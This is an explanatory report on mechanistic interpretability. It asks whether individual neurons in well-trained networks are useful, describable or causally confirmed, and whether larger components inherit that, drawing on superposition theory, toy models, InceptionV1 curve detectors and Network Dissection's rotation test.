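# Sensible neuron behaviour in well-trained neural networks, and whether larger components inherit it

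## Neurons, larger components and what "sensible" can mean

An artificial neural network is a long calculation made up of many small, similar steps. InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet), an image classifier that Google researchers built in 2014, takes the colour values of a photograph and outputs a probability for each of 1,000 categories, such as Labrador retriever. Thousands of hidden units, or neurons, lie between the photograph and the probabilities, and each one turns the numbers it receives into a new number. The neurons got their settings from training on labelled photographs, and nobody specified what any of these numbers should stand for.

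Suppose InceptionV1 correctly labels a photograph of a Labrador, and we examine what one of its neurons contributed. The neuron's activation might be high whenever a floppy ear is in view, or it might vary in a way that no person could name. Many people expect the first, because they think a network with sensible outputs must have sensible parts. They expect the same of the larger components that neurons form.

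Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Zoom In*, an essay on InceptionV1, that many researchers take meaningful neurons almost for granted, while many others think the well-known examples were misread. After thousands of hours of studying neurons, they thought that the typical neuron, or failing that some combination of neurons, is understandable. InceptionV1 may be a favourable case, though. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018), an earlier article on the same network, explained that it used InceptionV1 because "its neurons seem unusually semantically meaningful".

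### From one neuron to a well-trained network

A neuron computes

a = f(w·x + b).

Here x is the list of input numbers, w is a list of weights, one for each input, and w·x is the sum of their products. The bias b is a constant added to this sum. The function f is nonlinear; a common choice is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The result a is the neuron's activation, and people say the neuron fires when a is high. Feucht and Bau (2024), in *Neuron Interpretation*, give a small example without a bias. The inputs are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 and the weights are 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01, so the sum is 0.068 − 0.008 + 0.606 = 0.666, which ReLU leaves unchanged. A second neuron receives the same inputs but has weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, so its sum is −3.018 and its activation is zero.

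Neurons that take the same inputs form a layer, and their activations are the inputs of the next layer. In a convolutional network such as InceptionV1, a neuron applies the same small set of weights at every position of the image, so it produces a map of activations rather than the single number the simple formula gives. Some researchers call the whole map a channel and use "neuron" for one position in it. The more common usage, and the one to assume for image networks, counts the whole map as one neuron.

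Training sets the weights. It needs a loss L, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right labels. Gradient descent computes how L would change with a small change in each weight and bias, and moves all of them a little in the direction that lowers it:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ),

where θ stands for all the weights and biases together and η for the size of the step. In practice each step uses a small random batch of the training data (hence "stochastic" gradient descent), and training repeats the step a great many times.

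A low loss on the training data does not guarantee that a network will do well on new data. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the labels of an image collection with random ones and trained ordinary networks on the result with unchanged settings. The networks still learned to reproduce every training label. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) puts the error of such a network on new images at 90% where there are ten classes, which is no better than guessing. According to *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026), which restates the comparison, the same networks trained on the true labels reach a low error on both the training images and new ones.

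A network fits its data when it has a low error on its training examples, and it generalises when it has a low error on examples that played no part in its training. In this report, a well-trained network is one that generalises. A small gap between the two errors would not be enough, since a network that guesses does equally badly on both sets of examples. Fitting would not be enough either, since a network that has only memorised random labels gives perfect outputs on its own training photographs. If "sensible outputs" covered that case, there would be very little reason to expect a network with sensible outputs to have sensible neurons.

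### Three meanings of "sensible"

People who call a neuron sensible can mean at least three things, and much of the disagreement comes from sliding between them.

The neuron may be useful, meaning that the network performs worse without it. To test this, experimenters ablate the neuron, either by removing it or by fixing its activation at a constant such as zero, and measure how the network's accuracy changes. A neuron can be useful in this sense even if nobody understands it.

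"Sensible" may mean that a neuron is describable, so that a short human description predicts when it is active and when it is not. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, treat a description as an approximation of the function from input to activation. They use a toy case to show why it must be true of the inputs on which the neuron fires and false of the others. Six pictures show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and a neuron fires on the first three. "Animal" is true of all six pictures, including the three on which the neuron is silent. "Dog" is false of those three but misses the cat. Dividing the number of pictures where the description is true and the neuron fires by the number where either happens gives "animal" 0.5, "dog" 0.67 and "pet" 1. Testing only the pictures on which the neuron fires would not distinguish "pet" from "animal",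 because both are true of all three.

The description may also be causally confirmed, meaning that it predicts what changes when someone removes or alters the neuron as well as when the neuron fires. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) distinguish information that a network encodes from information that it uses. Their test for a language-model neuron that supposedly stands for years starts by recording the neuron's activation on the prompt "The year after 2000 is". The model then gets the same prompt with a different year, with the recorded activation in place of the neuron's own and everything else unchanged. If the neuron carries the year that the model uses, the answer should change to 2001. A neuron may fire on every year and still fail this test. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, a review of research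 into networks' internal mechanisms, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) complain that researchers have often treated descriptions as conclusions when they were still hypotheses.

A hypothetical neuron shows that a neuron can be useful without being describable. It is in a middle layer of a photograph classifier that gets 75% of new photographs right. Fixing the neuron's activation at zero lowers this to 73.8%, so the neuron is useful. It fires on photographs of lace curtains, wet gravel, certain beetles and bicycles at dusk. Someone looks at the twenty photographs that activate it most and describes what they share as "fine repeated texture". This description does badly on new photographs. The neuron fires on only 30 out of 100 photographs that show a fine repeated texture, and only 25 out of 100 photographs on which it fires show one. If no other short description does better, the neuron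 is not describable, and there is no description for an intervention to confirm. The neuron can still be useful because the next layer adds its activation to those of hundreds of other neurons, and the sum can separate beetles from buttons even when no single activation does.

Now change the case a little. The neuron fires strongly on lace and on almost nothing else, and "lace" gets 95 out of 100 right in both directions. It has become describable. The natural prediction is that without it the classifier will do worse on lace curtains. But suppose that the curtains keep their correct labels, because other neurons carry the same information, and that the lost accuracy falls on beetles, which drive the neuron too weakly for anyone to have counted it as firing. Then "lace" is a good account of when the neuron fires and a bad account of what it does for the network. (The opposite combination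 is just as easy to construct. A neuron may fire on every dog and on nothing else while the next layer gives it weights close to zero, and then removing it changes nothing.)

A real case comes closer to satisfying all three. In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied a network that sorts photographs by type of scene. They removed the 512 neurons in one layer one at a time and picked the four whose removal most damaged the network's ability to recognise ski resorts. These four matched snow, mountains, houses and trees. With all four set to zero, the network's accuracy at telling ski resorts from other scenes fell from 81.4% to 64.0%, where guessing gives 50%. This is roughly what the descriptions suggest would happen, but it is weaker evidence than a prediction made in advance, because the experimenters picked the neurons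 by the damage and read off the descriptions afterwards. The experiment also shows that a neuron's usefulness depends on the task. Removing the 20 neurons that mattered most for ski resorts brought accuracy on that class close to guessing, but lowered accuracy over all scene types only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

### Features, shared neurons and the choice of basis

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, either with one neuron or with a direction, which is a weighted combination of several neurons in a layer. A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one kind of input and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated kinds. InceptionV1 has a polysemantic neuron that fires on cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked whether these inputs share some subtle property by generating images that activate the neuron as strongly as possible. The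 images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with nothing in common. The review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) notes that monosemantic and polysemantic neurons can occur in the same layer.

Superposition is one way polysemantic neurons can arise. The network represents more features than it has neurons by having features share neurons, which does little harm as long as those features rarely occur together. For example, InceptionV1 has a clean car detector in a middle layer, but the next layer spreads the car feature over several neurons that mostly respond to dogs.

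The other way involves the basis, the set of directions in which somebody reads a layer's activations. The neuron basis, with one direction per neuron, is one of many possible bases. For example, a layer without its nonlinear function might have two neurons and two features, "cat" with strength c and "car" with strength r. If the first neuron computes c + r and the second c − r, both react to cats and to cars, so anyone who examines them one by one will call both polysemantic. But the layer has enough dimensions for both features. Adding the two activations gives 2c and subtracting the second from the first gives 2r, so in another basis each feature has its own direction. *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts* (2025) explicitly distinguishes superposition, where the directions of different features overlap, from cases where the features are at right angles to one another but not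 aligned with the neurons.

A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to find better directions. It is trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a few active features from a very large set, but the rewriting loses some information. Sharkey and colleagues cite a case in which researchers replaced the original activations in OpenAI's language model GPT-4 with the output of an autoencoder with 16 million features. GPT-4 then performed only as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation.

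### Components larger than a neuron

A component is any part of a network larger than a neuron. The kinds of component differ most in who decides their boundaries.

A cluster is a group of neurons with strong connections to each other and weak connections to the rest. Its boundary depends mostly on training, which sets the weights, but also on the analyst, who chooses the grouping algorithm and usually the number of groups. Finding clusters doesn't require knowing what any of the neurons respond to.

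The analyst has a much larger role in defining a circuit. A circuit is a subset of a network's parts and connections that accounts for a particular behaviour, so the analyst has to choose the behaviour and decide which connections are too weak to include. The circuits in *Zoom In* often have fewer than a dozen features. One shows how InceptionV1 builds its detectors for curved lines from simpler curve and line detectors in an earlier layer, and leaves out many weaker connections. The analyst's role can be larger still. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* groups neurons separately for each photograph, and the groups for one photograph are of no use for the next.

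The network's designer sets the remaining boundaries, those of branches and experts, before training begins. Training determines what each branch or expert computes but does not change its boundaries. A branch is one of several parallel paths through part of a network. Some branches in InceptionV1 first reduce the number of incoming maps and then apply weights that cover a patch of three by three or five by five positions. An expert is one of several parallel subnetworks in a mixture-of-experts layer, where a trained router selects a few of them for each token (a word or a piece of one).

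These differences affect what we can conclude from finding an understandable component. If an analyst keeps the connections that make sense and drops the others, the resulting circuit will make sense partly because of that selection. If a branch turns out to specialise in something people recognise at once, such as colour, that specialisation doesn't come from an analyst's choice of boundary, though much of it may come from the architect's.

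Inheritance is the further claim that a component is understandable because its neurons are. This doesn't follow either, and it can fail in both directions. In an online discussion of *Zoom In*, one reader brought up Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a simple rule. Anyone can predict a single cell one step ahead from its neighbours, but there is no obvious way to tell whether it will be on after a million steps without running the whole grid. Another reader answered that Life has many stable patterns, and that someone who knows them can predict far more. If that is right, the understanding comes from the patterns and would not have come from studying cells one at a time. The two neurons that computed c + r and c − r are an example of failure in the other direction, since neither has a tidy description but together they separate cats from cars perfectly.

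Two questions therefore need evidence. The first is whether the individual neurons of a well-trained network are sensible, and in which of the three meanings. The second is whether sensible neurons make the clusters, circuits, branches and experts sensible too.

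## The argument from sensible outputs to sensible parts

People who expect sensible outputs to come from sensible neurons seldom spell out why. A full version of the argument needs at least these steps:

1. A well-trained network gives good outputs on examples that played no part in its training.
2. Every neuron in such a network helps to produce those outputs.
3. A neuron can help only by tracking some property of the input that a person could describe.
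4. Each of these properties has a neuron to itself.
5. Therefore every neuron is describable.
6. A component whose neurons are all describable is understandable as well.
7. Therefore the network's clusters, circuits, branches and experts are understandable.

Step 1 is true by definition, because a well-trained network is one that generalises. Steps 2, 3, 4 and 6 are real claims about networks, and any of them could be false.

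### What training guarantees

Gradient descent alone does not secure step 2. If a weight has no effect on the loss, its gradient is zero, so training never moves it and it keeps the random value it started with. Many training recipes add weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Training then lowers the sum

L + (λ/2)(w₁² + w₂² + …),

where λ is a small positive number that sets the strength of the penalty. Gradient descent comes to rest at a stationary point, where the slope of this sum with respect to each weight w is zero:

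∂L/∂w + λw = 0, and so ∂L/∂w = −λw.

Suppose λ is 0.001 and a weight has settled at 0.5. The slope of the loss is then −0.0005, so nudging the weight towards zero makes the loss slightly worse. If a weight had no effect on the loss, the slope would be zero and the equation would require the weight to be zero too, so any weight that stays nonzero must affect the loss.

The neuron discussed earlier fires on every dog, but the next layer does not use its output. If its outgoing weights are exactly zero, its incoming weights cannot affect the loss. At a stationary point, the incoming weights must therefore also be zero, so the neuron no longer responds to dogs or anything else.

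A slope only describes the effect of small changes, and ablating a neuron is a large change. A stronger result holds if training has found the lowest possible value of the penalised sum. Deleting a neuron removes its share of the penalty, which is λ/2 times the sum of its squared weights. The deletion must therefore raise L by at least that amount, since otherwise the smaller network would have a lower sum. If λ is 0.001 and the squared weights add up to 4, L rises by at least 0.002. Real training may not reach the lowest value, however. L is also the loss on the training data, so the result covers neurons that only help the network to memorise examples.

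This is a fair defence of step 2, but it doesn't support step 3. The derivation doesn't depend on what a neuron responds to, or even on whether the labels are correct. A network that has memorised random labels under weight decay satisfies the same equation at its stationary point. Its nonzero weights also affect the loss, even though the labels are unrelated to any property of the photographs that its neurons could track.

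True labels give a network properties worth tracking, but a person may have no words for them. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) saw this as a problem with defining a feature as a property that humans can understand. AlphaFold, a network that predicts protein shapes, might learn to detect a chemical structure that matters for its predictions but that nobody has a concept for. A neuron that tracked only this structure would be useful and monosemantic, but nobody could describe what it tracked.

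### Rotating a layer

Step 4 can fail even if every property that the network uses has a short description. Take a layer of two neurons without a nonlinear function, where one neuron holds the feature x₁ and the other holds x₂. Now rotate the pair by 45°:

h₁ = (x₁ − x₂)/√2 and h₂ = (x₁ + x₂)/√2.

Both neurons now respond to both features, like the earlier pair that mixed cats and cars. The next layer can undo the rotation by adjusting its own weights:

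x₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and x₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

For example, the features (3, 1) become activations of 1.41 and 2.83, from which the next layer recovers exactly (3, 1). The outputs are the same for every input, so the two networks are equally accurate on any test. A rotation also leaves the sum of the squared weights unchanged, so the weight decay penalty is the same too, and training doesn't favour the network with clean neurons.

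For this reason, the survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines superposition by the directions of features rather than by the behaviour of neurons. Elhage and colleagues say a layer like this one has no privileged basis, since nothing in the architecture makes one set of axes special. They mostly reserve the word "neuron" for layers where something, usually a nonlinear function, does make one set special.

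Adding ReLU breaks the rotated layer. On the input (0, 1), its two sums are −0.71 and 0.71. ReLU replaces the negative sum with zero, so the next layer recovers (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). The unrotated layer passes (0, 1) on correctly, so it has the lower loss, and training now favours the unmixed neurons. This is the best argument for step 4, but it has limits.

Adding a bias can avoid the problem. If the features lie between 0 and 1, adding 0.71 to h₁ keeps it from going negative, and the next layer can subtract the 0.71. Elhage and colleagues saw something similar in trained models. When the models had hidden biases, training made them all positive, so the neurons behaved as if they had no ReLU.

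Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, showed that such a bias raises a neuron's average squared activation, or "activity energy". They considered independent features that range from −a to a, and neurons that compute a weighted sum of them plus a bias and never go negative. A neuron with weights 0.8 and −0.6 can reach −1.4a before the bias is added, so it needs a bias of 1.4a. A neuron that carries a single feature with weight 1 varies just as much, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, but it needs a bias of only a, so its activity energy is lower. They proved that, for a fixed total variance, the layers with the least activity energy are those where each neuron responds to at most one feature.

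Ordinary training doesn't penalise activity energy, though. In one simulation, Whittington and colleagues trained a network with one hidden layer on mixtures of six independent quantities. The neurons separated the six quantities when training penalised negative activations, activity energy and large weights together. Dropping any one penalty left the neurons mixed. A deeper ReLU network, trained on nonlinear data with all the constraints, had unmixed neurons only in its later layers.

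The other way round the problem is to use more neurons. Any number z satisfies

z = ReLU(z) − ReLU(−z),

so a layer can give each mixture two neurons, one for its positive part and one for its negative part. The next layer subtracts one from the other and undoes the rotation as before. This brings the error back to zero, and with it goes the pressure that the loss had put on the neurons to stay unmixed. Activity energy doesn't restore the pressure. Only one neuron in each pair is ever active, so the squared activations add up to h₁² + h₂², which equals x₁² + x₂². The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that neurons are linear in the features and these are not. (In a correction to a second, more general theorem, Whittington and colleagues added that assumption explicitly, along with others the result needs.)

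Weight decay may still favour the unmixed layer. If the features are never negative, the unmixed layer needs two neurons and the rotated one needs three, so the rotated layer has a larger penalty. But if the features can be positive or negative, both layers need four neurons and the penalties are equal.

Some training methods make it less likely that a network will represent each property with a single neuron. Dropout silences random neurons at every training step. At a rate of 10%, a property represented by one neuron is lost in one step out of ten, while a property represented by three is lost in one out of a thousand. All three neurons could be fully describable, but the extra copies take up neurons that other features might have used.

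### More features than neurons

In the rotated layer there were enough neurons for every feature. Elhage and colleagues studied what happens when there are too few. The input to their toy model is a list of n features. Each feature is zero with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The model compresses the list x into a shorter list h of m numbers and then tries to rebuild it:

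h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Column Wᵢ of the matrix W is the direction in which the model stores feature i. Training minimises the squared error, with a weight Iᵢ for the importance of each feature:

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)².

Without the ReLU, the model never does better by storing more than m features in its m dimensions. Its loss behaves like the sum of two terms. The first, Σ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)², falls as the model stores more features. The second, the sum of Iⱼ(Wⱼ·Wᵢ)² over all pairs of different features, grows when their directions overlap. Once every dimension is taken, the added loss from overlap always cancels the benefit of storing another feature.

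ReLU lets a model store two features in one dimension and recover either one correctly when it is active alone. Suppose the model stores the first feature as +1 and the second as −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. When only the first feature is active, the model reads back x₁ for the first and −x₁ for the second, and ReLU turns −x₁ into zero, which is correct. Errors occur only when both features are active at once. For example, the input (1, 1) gives h = 0, so the model reads back (0, 0).

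Whether sharing is worthwhile therefore depends on how often the features coincide. Let p = 1 − S be the chance that a feature is active, and suppose that the two features are independent and equally important. The expected squared error is p²/3 with sharing, and p/3 − p²/4 if the network instead stores one feature properly and always guesses the average value of the other. If the features are always active, the error from sharing is four times larger (0.333 against 0.083). If each is active 5% of the time, it is about nineteen times smaller (0.0008 against 0.016). Sharing has the lower error when p is below 4/7.

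The saving depends on the nonlinear readout. Shi and colleagues give the same case as an example. As the two features become rarer, a ReLU readout recovers nearly all of their variation, while every linear readout misses at least half.

Elhage and colleagues also trained models to store five features of different importance in two dimensions. When the features were always active, the model stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

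Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72° apart. If the directions have length 1 and one feature has the value 1, its two neighbours get a reading of cos 72° = 0.31 and the other two features get −0.81. ReLU removes the negative readings. A slightly negative bias can reduce the 0.31 readings, but it also reduces the reading for the active feature.

A change of basis would make the rotated layer's neurons clean again, but it can't do the same for two neurons that represent five features as a pentagon. No two of the pentagon's directions are opposite each other, so any axis in the plane is perpendicular to at most one of them. Whatever the basis, each neuron therefore responds to at least four of the five features.

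The hidden numbers in this model have no nonlinear function, so one could object that they aren't really neurons. Elhage and colleagues answered this with a version that has a ReLU in the hidden layer, ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 models for each level of sparsity they show and kept the one with the lowest loss:

| How often each feature is active | Neurons in the best model |
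|---|---|
| 50% of the time or more | All five carry one feature each |
| About 20% to 50% | Three carry one feature each; the other two share three features |
| About 5% to 8% | All five are polysemantic and together carry eight features |

These models are the best of a thousand, so their mixed neurons can't be the result of poor training. When features are rare, the lowest-loss network has mixed neurons. This goes against the expectation, which its critics call representational optimism, that better performance brings cleaner internals. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, likewise describes polysemantic neurons as possibly an efficient code and not necessarily a failure of training.

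It is much less clear how far this applies to real networks. The toy features are independent, and the hidden ReLU in the ten-feature model does nothing useful, because the task is only to copy the input. Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear what would generalise. A separate toy model in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) matches theirs in its main qualitative features. It treats each feature as using a share of a fixed total capacity, which the number of dimensions limits. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (2025) reports that changing the strength of weight decay is a good way to change how much superposition a toy model has, so the penalty that makes every surviving weight useful also affects how many features share a neuron.

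Whether step 4 holds therefore depends on the network and its data. It is most plausible when a layer has a nonlinear function, enough neurons, and features that are often active, and least plausible when a network needs many rare features, as a language model presumably does. Elhage and colleagues thought that clean neurons were rare in large language models, whereas many neurons in the early layers of InceptionV1, such as its curve detectors, matched features.

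### From neurons to components

Step 6, the inheritance claim, would need its own defence even if every neuron were describable. Olah and colleagues argue for it with a question: if we understand the features in two neighbouring layers, shouldn't we also understand the connections between them? *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, similarly claims that if every neuron stood for one feature, understanding a whole network would be as tractable as characterising all its neurons and their connections.

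This argument is convincing for a single connection. The car detector in InceptionV1 has positive weights from wheel detectors at the bottom of its field of view and from window detectors at the top, which makes sense given what the neurons detect. Weights can't be read this way when the neurons are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, there are effectively 25 connections, which can't be considered individually because a single weight sets them all. A path through three such neurons has 125 combinations of meanings.

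Clean neurons remove that difficulty, but they don't make a long calculation understandable. The Game of Life objection to *Zoom In* applies quite literally to networks, because ReLU neurons can run Life. For each cell, let s be twice the number of live neighbours, plus one if the cell itself is alive. The rules of Life make the cell alive at the next step exactly when s is 5, 6 or 7. Four neurons compute this:

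ReLU(s − 4) − ReLU(s − 5) − ReLU(s − 7) + ReLU(s − 8).

The result is 1 when s is 5, 6 or 7 and 0 for every other possible count. All four neurons have perfect descriptions, since each fires when s is above a certain number. In a stack of a million of these layers, every neuron would still be describable. But those descriptions offer no obvious shortcut for working out whether a given cell will be alive at the end.

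One reply to the objection is that nobody trained this network, whereas trained networks learn from the real world. The real world is full of large structures, such as trees and cars, that recur and behave in similar ways even though their details differ, and a network that learns from it may come to reflect its structure. By contrast, SHA-256, a standard function for scrambling data, was deliberately designed to leave no such regularities to exploit. Conway's Game of Life does have such regularities, and an algorithm called Hashlife runs it far faster by reusing patterns that repeat.

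The reply gives a good reason to look for understandable structure in trained networks. It doesn't show that larger components inherit sensible behaviour from neurons, because the structure it predicts comes from the world and exists at the scale of trees and cars. Someone could find that structure without understanding any neuron, and understanding every neuron wouldn't guarantee finding it.

Another reader in the same discussion worried that researchers might learn to explain 95% of a network's weights while the other 5% did something important. One proposed check was to rebuild the network from the explained part alone and measure how much its performance drops. A large drop would show that the explanation had missed something important.

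Inheritance also fails in the other direction. A search that first discarded polysemantic neurons would discard the rotated layer, even though the layer and its readout together pass on both features unchanged.

### Organs and the strong feature hypothesis

In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) describes a more ambitious hope for larger structure. Olah compares much of the earlier work on circuits to the study of tiny veins and considers whether networks also have something like a heart or a respiratory system. This hope doesn't depend on step 6. Large language models have millions of neurons and probably many more features, so even a complete list of understood features could be too long for anyone to understand. Olah therefore looks for organisation among the features. They might form families that vary along one dimension, such as orientation, or related features might have stronger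 connections to each other than to the rest.

Olah sees small parts as a way to check claims about large ones. Mathematicians rarely work directly from axioms, but they can go back to them when a claim is in doubt. A large-scale claim about a network should likewise be one that researchers could, with effort, break down into claims about features and weights.

Superposition gets in the way of this plan. Features that rarely occur together interfere least, so the best arrangement puts unrelated features on the same neurons. The weights of those neurons then connect features that are unrelated. Olah expects the larger structure to reappear if researchers can undo superposition, but describes the whole essay as extremely speculative. Most of its examples come from image networks.

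A critic who works on sparse autoencoders doubts that undoing superposition would be enough. The critic thinks the claim that networks represent many things as directions in their activations is well supported, but distinguishes it from the strong feature hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, networks represent everything this way, and each direction stands for something a person could understand in isolation. If that were true, a long enough list of features would completely describe the network.

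One objection is that it's unclear what counts as a simple concept. "Dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds, so it isn't obvious whether a network should have a feature for dogs, one for greyhounds, or both. A longer catalogue of features also isn't necessarily better. If a network represents coloured shapes with three features for colour and three for shape, a sparse autoencoder with spare capacity might learn nine features, one for each combination, and fail to separate colour from shape.

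Other features might make sense only within the calculation they belong to. A computer program that repeats a step ten times needs a counter. The counter has a definite job, but it corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output, so listing the inputs on which it is high would explain very little. Networks may contain similar features, which would have their own directions but still fail the usual test for a describable neuron.

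The critic's most radical objection is that some knowledge may not be stored as a feature. AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. It may choose one move over another because a search 200 moves deep rated it higher. No variable in the program then needs to hold the reason for the choice, even if one holds the choice itself. DeepMind built the search into AlphaZero, and the critic would be surprised to find a literal tree search inside a language model's weights. The example shows only that a system can act on knowledge that no single part of it represents.

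Olah and the critic disagree more about where to begin than about larger structure. Olah would recover the features first and then look for organisation among them. The critic thinks the calculation may sometimes come first, with features as its by-products, so a researcher would have to understand the component to understand its parts. The critic does not conclude that looking for features is pointless. The weak claim is enough for finding out whether a network represents some particular thing, but inferring from a catalogue of features that nothing else is going on in the network requires the strong claim.

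## What makes single neurons fire

The number of describable neurons depends on the network and its data, so researchers can't derive it from theory. They have had to look at trained networks, and they have studied InceptionV1 in unusual detail.

### Neurons in InceptionV1

The best-known examples are a family of curve detectors in an early layer. Each one responds to curved lines with a radius of around 60 pixels in a particular orientation, and together they cover every orientation. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves:

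1. Images generated to activate one of the neurons as strongly as possible show curves.
2. The photographs that activate it most contain curves in the expected orientation. Those that activate it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves that are slightly turned.
3. On artificial pictures, it fires for curves near its own orientation but not strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
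4. If someone gradually rotates a photograph that activates it, it stops firing and the detector for the next orientation starts.
5. Its incoming weights amount to a procedure for detecting curves.
6. The later neurons that use its output detect things that involve curves, such as circles and spirals.
7. When the researchers set the weights by hand to carry out the same procedure, the resulting neurons behaved much like the trained ones.

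The artificial pictures are especially informative because they include shapes on which a curve detector should not fire. The handwritten weights test the account of how the neurons work, since a badly mistaken account would have produced neurons that behaved differently. Olah and colleagues conceded that they could have missed a rare second trigger, and they didn't know what many of the smaller incoming weights were for. None of the seven arguments involves removing a curve detector to see how the network's output changes, so they are much stronger evidence that these neurons can be described than of what the network would lose without them.

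High-low frequency detectors in InceptionV1 fire when there is fine detail on one side of their field of view and smooth texture on the other. They puzzled the researchers at first, but now seem to be one of several ways the network finds the edges of objects, because the background of a photograph is often out of focus. These neurons are easy to describe, but people would have been less likely to predict them than curve detectors, and a list of concepts drawn up beforehand would probably not include them.

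Later layers are harder to study because several descriptions can fit the photographs that activate a neuron. One neuron fires on photographs of dogs' heads, but it could be detecting snouts anywhere in a large area, or a kind of fur that only grows on heads. Images generated to activate it show a snout, eyes and fur arranged roughly as they are on a head, so "dog head" is the better description.

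Another such neuron responds to dog heads facing either left or right. The photographs look quite different but share an obvious subject, so Olah and colleagues don't call the neuron polysemantic. They use that term for 4e:55, the neuron mentioned earlier that fires on cat faces, car fronts and cat legs.

In the 2020 slides *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs*, Olah reported that the group understood about 3,000 of the network's roughly 10,000 neurons "quite well", with about 80% coverage in the early layers. If coverage means the share of neurons understood, it must have been below 30% in the rest of the network. Some of the other 7,000 neurons may still have had descriptions, because the slides don't separate neurons that resisted explanation from neurons that nobody had examined closely. The researchers also relied on their own judgement to count the 3,000, and didn't require each description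 to reach a set score on new photographs.

We couldn't learn what is typical even from a complete tally of InceptionV1, since some researchers chose to work on this network partly because its neurons seemed unusually meaningful. Olah and colleagues also found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, VGG19 and a residual network, all image classifiers with different designs. This is some evidence that InceptionV1's early layers aren't peculiar, although they called it anecdotal. But *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* mentions networks trained to play Atari games, which seemed largely to lack features of this kind. *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) describes hidden neurons near the output of an image classifier that tended to respond to a variety of concepts. The image generated for one of them was a hybrid of a yellow dog and a bathtub.

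### Neurons compared with other directions

Finding describable neurons doesn't show that neurons are special. A neuron is one direction in its layer's activation space. If nearly every direction were describable, neurons would be too, and the neuron basis would be no better than any other.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, compared single neurons with random directions in the same layer. Let φ(x) be the list of activations in a layer when the input is x. To see what neuron i responds to, they found the test images with the highest values of φ(x)·eᵢ, where eᵢ is a list of zeros with a single 1 in position i. They then replaced eᵢ with a random direction v, which mixes all of the layer's neurons, and found the images with the highest values of φ(x)·v.

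In a network that reads handwritten digits, the images that most strongly activated one neuron shared an "upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke", while those that scored highest along a random direction in activation space shared an "upper straight stroke, or lower round stroke". AlexNet gave a similar result on photographs. The researchers concluded that meaning lies in the space as a whole rather than in individual neurons.

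However, Szegedy and colleagues judged the images by eye and looked only at those with the highest activations. If a network places similar images close together in its activation space, the top images for any direction will tend to be similar. Looking only at top images also can't establish whether a description of them is false of the images on which the neuron doesn't fire. They acknowledged that their analysis didn't explain what happens on other inputs.

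In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) replaced the judgement by eye with a score. They assembled images in which people had marked, mostly pixel by pixel, where each of 1,197 concepts appears, including objects, parts of objects, materials, textures and colours. A neuron counted as firing wherever its activation was in its own top 0.5%. They scored each neuron on each concept using the ratio from the earlier example of dogs and pets, but measured areas of images instead of counting pictures. If a neuron's highest score was above 0.04, they called it a detector for the concept that gave that score.

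The 0.04 threshold is low. If the neuron's area and the concept's area are the same size, an overlap of about 8% of either area is enough to reach it. The researchers reported that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks. They also asked people to check the labels against 15 image patches that strongly activated each neuron. These raters accepted human-written descriptions from earlier work for 194 of the 256 neurons in the last convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. For those 194, they accepted the automatic label 71% of the time. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the automatic labels, because the list had too few suitable concepts for simple colours and textures.

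To compare neurons with other directions, the researchers applied a random rotation to the 256 activations of that last convolutional layer and counted how many different concepts had a detector. The count fell by 80%. They also tried smaller rotations, and the count fell steadily as the rotation increased.

The rotation didn't make the network less accurate, because adjusting the next layer undoes it, as in the two-neuron example earlier. Good outputs therefore don't guarantee describable neurons in a real network either. But the test shows that training had produced a basis in which many more neurons matched concepts than in a random basis, although the outputs didn't require this.

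*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports the test on two networks, and rotating the layer significantly reduced the number of matches in both. For most of the five concepts the paper illustrates, the best single neuron also matched the concept better than the best direction in the rotated layer did.

These results don't quite contradict what Szegedy and colleagues saw. Ten pictures can easily have something in common even if the direction used to select them is a poor match for any concept across a large collection of images. But the rotation test is much better evidence on whether neurons are special, because its numerical score counts both the places where the neuron fires without the concept and the places where the concept appears without the neuron firing.

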